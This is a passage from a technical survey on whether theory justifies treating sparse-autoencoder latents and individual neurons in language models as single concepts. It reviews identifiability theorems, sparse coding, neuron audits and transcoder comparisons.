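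Transformers also use attention, which has no counterpart in the two-layer proof. An attention head moves information between positions in a text by taking a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier positions. If 20 features are active at each position and a head spreads its attention evenly over 10 positions, it can bring in 200 features, each at a tenth of its strength, while a head that attends to one position brings in only 20. The weights also depend on the text, so each feature's coefficient is multiplied by a number that depends on which other features are present.

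Many SAEs read the residual stream, a vector that runs through the whole transformer and to which every layer adds its output. No ReLU acts on its individual coordinates. Apart from some details of normalisation, one could rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the network's predictions. The task therefore doesn't favour coordinates that line up with features. Training can still favour some axes, because the usual optimiser, Adam, scales the updates for each coordinate separately. One can still ask whether the neurons inside each layer align with features, because their incoming weights are directions in the residual stream.

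### Theorems about training more layers

Most early proofs about training deep networks treated them as kernel methods, which fit the labels using features fixed in advance. Such proofs can't explain how an inner layer learns its features. *Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proves that a variant of gradient descent can train a "student" network of many layers to find the hidden features of a fixed "teacher" network by matching the labels the teacher produces. The student has the same pattern of connections as the teacher but more neurons. Both networks square their weighted sums instead of applying a ReLU, so each layer doubles the degree of the polynomial that the network can compute.

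They illustrate the process with the target

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

Ideally, a lower layer would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and a higher layer would use it to build the last term. But a lower layer trained alone fits a degree-4 polynomial to the whole target, and might learn (x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴. The x₃ comes from the last term. Once the higher layer learns that term, the lower layer no longer needs to approximate it, and x₃ drops out of the lower layer's polynomial. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction.

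The theorem shows that if the student's first few layers already fit the labels well, each layer's hidden features match the teacher's up to a rotation or reflection, with a squared error limited by how much the next, untrained layer contributes to the labels. For example, suppose three successive layers contribute with weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Ignoring constants, training the middle layer reduces the error in the lowest layer's features from around 0.01 to around 0.0001.

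Theorems about a single hidden layer may not describe the first layer of a deep network, because a first layer that has to fit the labels by itself may learn different features from one with more layers above it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained only the first layer of AlexNet for 80 epochs, until its filters stopped improving. They then trained all the layers together, and the first layer's filters improved again.

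However, the theorem's hidden features are polynomials of Gaussian or similar inputs and are non-zero on almost every input, so there is no sparse code for an SAE to find. If the features were sparse, the result would be close to what SAE users need, because a rotated sparse vector is a sparse sum of orthogonal directions. Without sparsity, an SAE's training objective doesn't favor the teacher's features over a rotation of them.

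There is no superposition either. Layer ℓ has roughly d^(1/2^ℓ) hidden features, where d is the number of inputs, so a million inputs give about 32 features in the second layer and 6 in the third. The theorem also requires the number of layers to grow more slowly than log log d, which is only about 2.6 for a million inputs, so it describes a limit far beyond practical sizes.

Another approach starts from sparse codes at every layer. Bowren (2021), in *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications*, considers the problem of finding the non-negative code a that minimises

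½‖x − Φa‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ.

If the columns φᵢ of the dictionary Φ have length 1 and are at right angles, the exact solution is

aᵢ = max(0, φᵢ·x − λ),

which is a ReLU neuron with bias −λ. With the two axes as atoms and λ = 0.5, the input (2, 0.3) has the code (1.5, 0). A deep ReLU network can then be seen as a stack of sparse coders, in which each layer's code is the data for the next.

In this model, an inner layer has a sparse linear code by assumption. Bowren interprets the architecture but doesn't prove that training produces such a network. The interpretation fails for positive biases. It also requires orthogonal weight vectors, because otherwise a single ReLU step no longer gives the best code. Neither this work nor *Backward Feature Correction* covers a transformer trained on sparse data.

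### Networks that make the same predictions

We can avoid the difficulties of training by considering only networks that already predict well. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study networks whose last step has the form

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

Here f(x) is the last hidden layer's activation vector for input x, and g(y) is a learned vector for label y. Language models such as GPT-2 have this form, with the possible next tokens as labels.

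Suppose a second network, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every input. For any two labels a and b, taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities removes the denominator and leaves

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).

Each pair of labels gives one linear equation. If the layer has M numbers and the labels are varied enough, M pairs give enough equations to write f′(x) as a fixed matrix times f(x).

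For instance, suppose two networks each have three labels and two activations in the last hidden layer, (f₁, f₂) in the first network and (f′₁, f′₂) in the second. The first network's label vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second's are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Comparing each of the last two labels with the first gives f₁ = f′₁ + f′₂ and f₂ = f′₁ − f′₂. The second network's activations must therefore be ((f₁ + f₂)/2, (f₁ − f₂)/2), whatever happens in its earlier layers.

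This proof needs at least M + 1 labels, which a language model with tens of thousands of tokens easily has. The vectors g(a) − g(b) must also span all M dimensions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) characterises networks that make the same predictions without this requirement. It also studies linear properties, such as the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" being parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, if one network has such a property, so does every network that makes the same predictions.

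Roeder and colleagues compared the four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layers of different models were much closer to being linearly related than three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last hidden layer. Later layers can undo many changes to a middle layer. For example, if a middle layer stored the cube of each number, the layers above could take the cube roots and produce the same output. So the theorem doesn't apply to the layers that SAE users study most.

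It also requires the predictions to be exactly equal, and small differences can matter a great deal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose predictions are close in distribution, with a small KL divergence, but whose representations are related by a non-linear map.

For example, suppose a network chooses between two labels and scores one 10 higher than the other. It then gives that label a probability of 99.995%. Raising the difference to 20 changes the KL divergence by only about 0.0004. A second network could double the difference on some inputs like this but not on others. Its predictions would nearly match the first network's, but its activations would not be a linear function of the first network's activations.

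### From matching networks to true variables

Two networks can agree with each other and still both represent the world in a distorted way. To connect activations to true features, one needs a model of where the data come from. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, assume that every input has d hidden variables, which form a vector z of length 1. Each class c has its own vector v_c, and the class's inputs cluster around it:

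p(z|c) ∝ exp(κ v_c·z),

where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. An unknown function, which can be highly non-linear, turns z into the input x. It must be continuous and must never turn two different vectors z into the same input.

If the classes are equally common, the true log-odds of class a against class b are κ(v_a − v_b)·z. A network with the lowest possible classification loss must reproduce them, so

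β(w_a − w_b)·f(x) = κ(v_a − v_b)·z,

where w_a and w_b are the classifier's weights for the two classes and β is a learned scale. These are the same equations as in Roeder and colleagues' proof, with the true variables in place of the second network. If the differences between class vectors span all d dimensions, f(x) must be a linear function of z. The network has undone the unknown function, up to a linear map.

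The linearity comes from assuming that the data's clusters have a shape that makes the log-odds linear in z. The network's last step computes log-odds that are linear in f(x). Like Zhou and Klindt's theorem on sparse variables, the result assumes linearity in the labels instead of the activations.

Reizinger and colleagues used simulated data to test how close real training comes to this ideal. They measured R², the share of the variance in the true variables that a linear function of the activations explains.

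| Simulated data | R² |
|---|---|
| 5 variables, 100 classes, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 10 variables instead of 5 | 97.2% |
| 20 variables instead of 5 | 82.1% |
| κ = 50 instead of 10 | 65.5% |
| Laplace distribution around each class vector | 85.4% |
| Normal distribution around each class vector | 99.6% |

The data in the first four rows satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the low scores there are presumably due to limited data and imperfect training. A fall to 82% with only 20 variables isn't encouraging for language models, which probably represent far more. But the last row suggests that linearity doesn't depend on the exact distribution.

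Some results on images also fit the theorem. In Shapes 3D, an artificial data set, a linear function of the pixels predicted an object's size with a correlation of 0.21, while a linear function of a trained convolutional network's activations predicted it with a correlation of 0.99. Linear classifiers applied to networks trained on ordinary photographs could also detect most of the properties that human annotators had labelled, although some, such as brightness, were detectable even in untrained networks.

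These tests show that a linear function can recover a variable from the activations, but an SAE also needs the activations to be a linear function of the variables. A layer that stores both z and z² passes the tests, since a linear function can read off z, but its activations lie on a curve. The two requirements are equivalent in the simulations, where the layer has as many numbers as there are variables, but not in the Shapes 3D test, where the layer had 512 numbers and the data only a few variables.

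### Klindt and colleagues' three steps

Even a perfect linear map leaves the variables mixed together. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, propose to separate them with sparse coding. Their argument has three steps:

1. Training a classifier makes its activations a linear function of the hidden variables, y = Φz.
2. If z is sparse enough, sparse coding recovers its entries from y, up to reordering and rescaling.
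3. Since the true variables are unknown, measures of how interpretable the codes are show whether the recovery worked.

Step 1 rests on Reizinger and colleagues' theorem. As further evidence, Klindt and colleagues gave an image model pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The activations for the combined picture were close to the sum of the activations for the other two. They found the same pattern in a sample of ten such examples, but not when they added the pixels instead of the activations. They also added the activations for a pink ball to those for an elephant and subtracted those for a plain ball. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the activations for a pink elephant.

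No data set can satisfy the assumptions of both step 1 and step 2 as they stand. In Reizinger and colleagues' model, the variables are spread over the whole sphere, so the probability that any of them is exactly zero is zero, but step 2 requires nearly all of them to be zero on every input. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. The simulations with other distributions suggest that step 1 might hold more generally, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

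Superposition widens the gap. The theorem for step 1 assumes that the layer has as many dimensions as variables, but under superposition it has fewer. Suppose there are three variables and a layer of two numbers. If the log-odds of the labels depend on all three variables separately, a linear classifier can't compute them from two numbers. The network then can't reach the optimum the theorem describes, so we no longer know that its activations are linear in z.

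The argument works if the log-odds depend on only two combinations of the variables, such as z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃. The best network can then represent these two sums, up to a linear map. In this representation, z₁, z₂ and z₃ have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and sparse coding can tell them apart if only one is active at a time. Zhou and Klindt's later theorem makes an assumption of this kind. For a language model, this assumption would mean that the odds between any two next words depend on perhaps millions of properties through only a few thousand weighted sums. This is a substantial claim about language, and training doesn't guarantee that it holds.

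Step 2 is plausible for large models, at least judging by how many features a layer could hold. The usual compressed sensing estimate, ignoring an unknown constant, is that a layer of 4,096 numbers could hold 16 million features with about 385 active at once. But this assumes a sparse linear code, which step 1 was supposed to provide.

A plain sum of concept directions loses some information. If a network represented "a blue triangle and a red square" by adding directions for blue, triangle, red and square, it would represent "a blue square and a red triangle" in the same way. A network that distinguishes the two must represent something more, such as which colour goes with which shape. Klindt and colleagues list this "binding problem" among their open questions. Giving each combination its own direction would keep the code linear, but the variables in z would then no longer be the simple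 concepts the argument began with.

Step 3 assumes that a true variable is always more interpretable than a mixture of several. In one test of interpretability, people see a list of words that activate a unit, plus one that doesn't, and pick the odd one out. Klindt and colleagues point out that the answer can depend on context. In the list "apple, orange, android", it is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if the topic is operating systems. The high scores that SAEs get on random transformers are a more serious problem, because they show that interpretable latents needn't be variables the network has learned.

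The published version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026), keeps the same three steps. Related experiments by Liu and colleagues offer some indirect support. They found that SAE latents were more alike across pretrained models than raw activations were, as one would expect if the models mix shared features in different ways. However, their theory assumes y = Az, so it can't supply the missing proof of step 1.

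### Word vectors as sums of senses

An older result connects a model of text to sparse coding without involving a deep network. Before transformers, researchers often represented each word, even one with several meanings, by a single vector learned from the words that appear near it. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses*, argued that such a word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had.

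Their model describes the topic at each point in a text by a hidden vector c, which changes slowly. The probability that word w appears is

p(w|c) = exp(v_w·c)/Z,

where v_w is the word's vector. In a simplified version of the derivation, we treat Z as constant and assume that c has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Observing w multiplies the probability density of c by a factor proportional to exp(v_w·c). Completing the square shows that the result is another Gaussian, with mean Σv_w. Therefore

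v_w = Σ⁻¹ E[c | w].

A word's vector is thus a linear function of the average topic in which the word appears. The topic is hidden, so the full theorem uses the average vector of the surrounding words instead.

Now suppose that "tie" refers to clothing in 80% of its uses and to a drawn game in the other 20%. Its average topic is 0.8 times the average for the clothing sense plus 0.2 times the average for the game sense. Because the formula is linear, the same holds for the vectors:

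v_tie = 0.8 v_clothing + 0.2 v_game.

This is only approximate, even within the model. If each sense follows the exponential formula, the probability of "tie" is a sum of two exponentials, which no single vector can reproduce exactly.

Arora, Li and colleagues tested the claim by creating artificial ambiguous words. They replaced two unrelated words with the same new word throughout a large collection of text, then learned the vectors again. The new word's vector lay close to the plane spanned by the two original vectors, as the theory predicts.

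One word's vector isn't enough to recover its senses, because there are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum. But the clothing sense of "tie" appears in the same kinds of text as "shirt" and "trousers", so its direction should also be a component of their vectors. Arora, Li and colleagues therefore fitted a single dictionary of about 2,000 atoms to the whole vocabulary, using at most five atoms for each word. Many atoms corresponded to recognisable topics, and the atoms used for an ambiguous word tended to match its different senses.

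They measured this with a "police lineup" test. The method was given an ambiguous word and a list of true and false senses, each described by a group of related words, and had to pick out the true ones. It did about as well as people who spoke English as a second language. Klindt and colleagues cite similar evidence from Faruqui and colleagues (2015), whose participants found the odd word out 57% of the time with the original word vectors and 71% of the time after sparse coding.

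The derivation explains why the vectors are sums, while the recovery theorems for SAEs assume that they are. The sums are sparse because most words have only a few senses. But the derivation doesn't prove that dictionary learning will find those senses, so that claim relies on the tests.

The result is also hard to extend to transformers. It concerns a table with one vector for each word, and the closest counterpart to that table in a transformer is the table of token embeddings at the input. In the middle layers, "tie" has a different activation vector in every sentence, and usually only one of its senses applies. An SAE trained on those layers has to separate the many properties of a particular passage, and the derivation gives no reason to expect those properties to add up linearly.

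## Do neurons in trained language models line up with single concepts?

The theorems don't establish what the neurons of a deep network learn, but researchers can inspect the neurons of trained language models. If most of them lined up with single concepts, neuron alignment might hold in real models, and the proofs would help explain why. But researchers could then interpret the neurons directly, so SAEs would need a separate justification.

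### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Bricken and colleagues rated their SAE's latents as more interpretable than the neurons of the one-layer model they studied. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, 2026) mentions this score and an OpenAI project, from the same year as the Bricken study, that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

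Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to several things. To explain why, they consider a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features that never occur together. Each feature predicts a different next word. If the neuron detects only the first feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it detects the first two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict the next word can therefore favor a neuron that responds to several features, even without superposition.

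### The claim that most neurons have one job

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues that the field misread its early evidence. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn. The retrained network had the same size and training data, but 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but didn't combine unrelated things.

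The best-known example of superposition also came from InceptionV1. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can take positive and negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These shares depend on which activations are weak enough to ignore and on what counts as one job. For instance, the neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam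 engines.

Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". This history explains why the neuron responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", even though they have nothing visible in common. But if the two were separate atoms at right angles, a neuron that weighted them equally would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each, so it could have one job in Cammarata's sense and still fail the theorems' standard of alignment.

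A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

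They then traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the resulting circuits into "modes", with random directions as a control. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents also experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because a description that captured only the broad topic could also do well. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which recovered 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

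These tests show that we can often predict when a neuron will fire strongly, and that strong firings affect the model's behavior. They don't show how many atoms make up the neuron's incoming weights.

### What a neuron reads and what it writes

The neurons in most current language models have two incoming weight vectors instead of one. For an input x from the residual stream, such a neuron computes

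g = w_gate·x
u = w_up·x
a = SiLU(g) × u,

and adds a × w_out to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. When the gate is wide open, the activation is therefore about

gu = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²].

A large positive activation needs an input along w_gate + w_up, and a large negative one needs an input along w_gate − w_up. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) therefore treat the positive and negative poles as separate units, each with its own reading direction. They also find that w_gate and w_up are roughly at right angles. If the two vectors also have equal lengths and a pole reads exactly one atom, the pole's reading direction has a cosine similarity of 1 with that atom, but each of the neuron's weight vectors has only 0.71. Testing the theorems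 on such a model therefore requires comparing atoms with these combined directions.

A neuron's output is simpler than its input, because it is always the same vector w_out multiplied by a positive or negative number. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge neurons mainly by this vector. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" in two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

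Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons that are each interpretable.

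A small change to Bricken and colleagues' example shows why training might produce a neuron like the one for "John". If the first two of the four features predict the same next word, a neuron that detects both lowers the loss to ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, while a neuron that detects one of them and one of the other features leaves it at 0.69. Next-word prediction thus favors grouping inputs that require the same output, however different the inputs are.

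This agrees with some of the theorems, but not with the one about single atoms. Shi and colleagues proved that neurons can learn the sum of all the atoms relevant to a label, and *Feature Averaging* proved that they can learn the average of all the clusters with the same label. In both cases, the neuron has one role and responds to several atoms. Cammarata's general car neuron may be similar, if each kind of car has its own atom. If there is also an atom for cars in general, the neuron may be aligned with that one, and the description "car neuron" fits both possibilities.

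Evidence about what a neuron writes can't settle whether it lines up with a single concept. In Allen-Zhu and Li's network, the output weights are all fixed at 1, so a neuron can only push one number up, or down through its mirror image. It would write the same thing whether it had learned one atom, three atoms or the sum of them all, and the dense mixture would be just as hard to detect from what it writes.

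*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) examines the incoming weights directly. The method multiplies a weight vector by the model's output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. It then searches for nearby directions that score a few tokens far above or below the rest. After finding one such direction, called a channel, it hides the channel's main tokens and searches again, 50 times in all. Together, the channels reproduce the original vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

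They applied this to 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, using w_gate for the reading side. A language model described each channel and wrote texts that did and didn't match the description. For 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the layer, the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the non-matching ones. The figure was 33% to 49% for the residual-stream SAE latents that best matched the weights, and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Removing a channel from the weights selectively suppressed the neuron's response to the corresponding inputs.

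This is the most direct evidence against the idea that each reading vector is one atom plus a small remainder. It doesn't show how many concepts a typical neuron reads, because the method always looks for 50 channels and many of them failed the test. Directions that stand out in the vocabulary also may not be the atoms of the data. Avrahamy and colleagues split writing vectors into several channels too. This can be consistent with Shone and Dunlap's 1%, because Shone and Dunlap count only unrelated concepts, and several channels of one neuron can be related.

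### Comparing neurons with learned latents

Shabalin and Piotrowski compare neurons with transcoder latents by their weights, without relying on descriptions. Neurons and latents read from and write to the same spaces, so cosine similarity can compare both their input weights and their output weights. They studied 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They counted a latent as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron's weights.

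Such latents were a minority of each dictionary but were active much more often than the others. In the late layers of the Gemma models, they made up from 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest, but accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all activations. They were rare in early layers.

These latents also accounted for most of the match between the transcoder and the original computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the two, the matrices that describe how the output responds to small changes in the input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with that of the original neurons. The neuron-matched latents alone also reached about 0.3, while the other latents reached about 0.05.

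They then trained pairs of transcoders with different random seeds on this layer. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 appeared in both runs, and 7,600 of those matched neurons. With a million latents, about 30 times as many, only 22,000 appeared in both runs, close to the 20,480 poles in the layer itself. Many of the unmatched latents in these TopK transcoders stayed close to their random starting weights, although this was less true of a JumpReLU version. Neuron-matched latents made up only 13% to 25% of activations in the TopK runs, so the share depends heavily on the transcoder.

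If neurons were aligned with atoms, some of that alignment would carry over to the matching latents, but perhaps not much. Suppose a neuron has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with an atom and 0.7 with a latent. The two angles are about 26° and 46°. In the worst case they add up, and the similarity between the latent and the atom is only 0.32.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders with the original neurons after keeping only the strongest activations.

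| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | neurons did better, after training a linear correction |
| Reconstructing the layer's output | transcoders did better |
| Identifying labelled concepts with one unit | neurons matched or beat transcoders on all eight comparisons |
| Telling one unit's strongest inputs from another's | about equal |
| The same, across the whole range of activation | transcoders did better |
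| Strongest example contains the chosen two-word phrase | 75.6% for transcoders, near 0% for neurons |

The first result may overstate how well the neurons do, because the correction, unlike a standard transcoder, was trained directly to preserve the model's predictions. The last result shows an advantage for transcoders. Neurons could still distinguish text with a given phrase from text without it very accurately, but no single neuron was devoted to the phrase. Similarly, three polysemantic neurons became active when Gemma translated the Russian word for "red". The transcoder combined groups of two to four neurons into cleaner "red" latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure whether the model itself represents such latents.

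Tracing a computation can take as few neurons as SAE latents. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit, or set of units, that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. Earlier comparisons had used coordinates of the vector that a layer of neurons writes to the residual stream. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, they reproduced the behavior almost perfectly using about 200 neurons, with all the others held at their average values.

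*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched for groups of neurons with a shared function and found some that were smaller still. Six neurons largely controlled the choice of the article "an". Removing them changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four neurons that are always on, but removing all the others in the six layers concerned, changed the predictions by only 0.053. The search left many prompts unexplained, perhaps because their computations involve too many neurons.

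### Objections to the new evidence

Goodfire's sparsity result comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models are therefore proportionally sparser, but explaining a single prediction means examining more neurons.

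This growth also looks too fast for the alignment theorem. Allen-Zhu and Li require the number of active atoms to stay below the square root of the number of dimensions, and their network has only slightly more neurons than dimensions. In Gemma 3, the total number of neurons grew 36-fold and the number needed per token grew about 20-fold. The number needed therefore grew as the 0.84 power of the total, compared with the 0.5 power for a square root. The comparison is rough, because the neurons needed on a token aren't a count of active atoms, and adding layers raises both numbers in proportion. Still, it gives no sign that these models are as sparse as the theorem assumes.

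inneratom-ai also points out that the Goodfire test left alone the "shared expert", a group of neurons that processes every token. Counting it raises the share of active neurons kept from about 8% to 18% under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. It is unclear whether this applies to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

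A neuron may also do one thing on common kinds of text and another on inputs the researchers didn't try. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on tokens known to cause strange behavior, and on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. This objection matters most for safety, since researchers want to anticipate behavior in unfamiliar situations. It applies to SAEs too, because their training and the descriptions of their latents both depend on a choice of text.

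The focus on strong activations is also a limitation. Neurons did worse than transcoder latents when Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled from the whole range of activation, and weak activations could still carry information collectively. Some researchers still regard neurons as the wrong unit. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assume that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on the context, and recommend dictionary learning as a remedy.

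### Where sparse autoencoders may still be needed

Even if every neuron lined up with a single concept, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the model. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition-like compression in the stream but not among the neurons, partly because the stream needs compression much more and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference. Linsefors also cites the weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, in which the layers of neurons had fewer active pieces than neurons.

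The residual stream's coordinates aren't completely arbitrary. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) finds that individual coordinates show similar patterns of response across independently trained models, perhaps because some coordinates get most of their input from a few neurons. But these axes don't provide a full set of natural units, so finding out what the stream carries at one point, including what attention has brought in from earlier tokens, still requires a method for finding directions. An SAE is one candidate.

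Some applications don't require neurons to line up with single concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using their descriptions, the inputs that activated them most strongly and what they add to the residual stream. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had received further training.

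However, successful steering is weak evidence that a direction represents one concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these effects, so neurons and SAE latents may show them less. But the same direction can have different effects at different strengths, so a neuron that always writes the same vector need not always have the same effect.

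## What would have to be proved to justify sparse autoencoder features?

An argument from a network's training to the meaning of an SAE's latents needs five statements to hold together. In the formulas below, s lists the strengths of the atoms in an input, and a is the layer's activation vector. D is a fixed matrix whose columns are the layer's true features, and z now lists their coefficients in activation space. The latent matched to column Dᵢ has value fᵢ and decoder column wᵢ. F is the part of the network after the layer.

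| Link | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training gives the layer activations that are sparse sums of fixed directions, plus a small error. | a = Dz + e, with z sparse and e small |
| 2 | Each coefficient follows one atom, or a stated function of several atoms. | zᵢ = gᵢ(s) |
| 3 | D and z satisfy the conditions of a recovery theorem, with realistic frequencies and correlations. | (D, P(z)) ∈ C, where P(z) is the distribution of z and C is the set the theorem allows |
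| 4 | The SAE that researchers actually train has a latent for each column, which points the right way and is active at the right times. | cos(wᵢ, Dᵢ) ≈ 1 and fᵢ ≈ zᵢ |
| 5 | Changing the latent changes the output as changing the atom would. | F(a + t·wᵢ) ≈ F(a′), where a′ is the activation vector after the atom's strength changes in the input |

Links 1 to 4 would justify saying "this latent is a feature of the data". Saying "the network uses it" also requires link 5.

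Someone who wants only the network's own variables, whatever they correspond to in the data, can drop link 2. Link 5 then has no atom to refer to, so the comparison becomes F(a + t·wᵢ) ≈ F(a + t·Dᵢ). This nearly follows from link 4 if the later layers respond smoothly. But both sides could equal F(a), so one would also have to show that they differ from it.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* grades evidence about features on a similar scale of six levels. At the lowest level, the activations carry some information about the feature, and at the highest, an account based on the feature predicts behavior it was not fitted to. The third level is identifying the right direction, and the fifth is changing behavior through it. The levels don't imply one another, so a successful intervention doesn't establish that the direction is right.

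### What the layer contains (links 1 and 2)

Link 1 is trivially true if D can have any number of columns, because every activation vector could then have its own column. A useful theorem has to limit the number of columns in advance.

The missing theorem would start from gradient descent on a prediction task and bound the error e in a middle layer with fewer neurons than features. The closest results each cover only part of this. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem implies activations that are nearly sparse sums, but for a layer with more neurons than atoms. The toy models of superposition have fewer neurons than features and exact sparse sums, but their hidden layers are linear and their task is to copy the input. Zhou and Klindt cover a prediction task, but only at the lowest possible loss and only in the last layer.

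Researchers could test link 1 on a language model by measuring how activations change between paired texts that differ in a single property, such as being in French. If the change has a different direction for recipes than for news reports, "French" is not a single column. Link 1 could still hold if French recipes and French news had their own columns, but splitting properties this way would soon push the number of columns past the limit.

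Curved features, such as the circles described earlier, are a less clear-cut problem. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives each feature its own subspace instead of a column, and warns that SAEs may use extra latents to cover a curve instead of learning rarer features. Peng and colleagues reply that curves are compatible with ordinary features. If the strengths of a few features are correlated in the right way, their sums trace out a curve. Small sets of latents reproduced the curves that an embedding model forms for dates and colors. On that view, link 1 still holds, but link 3 is harder to satisfy because the features are strongly correlated.

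The results on linear identifiability come closest to proving link 2, since they connect the last layer to the variables behind the data. But they assume that the log-odds of the labels are linear in those variables, and they don't cover the middle layers.

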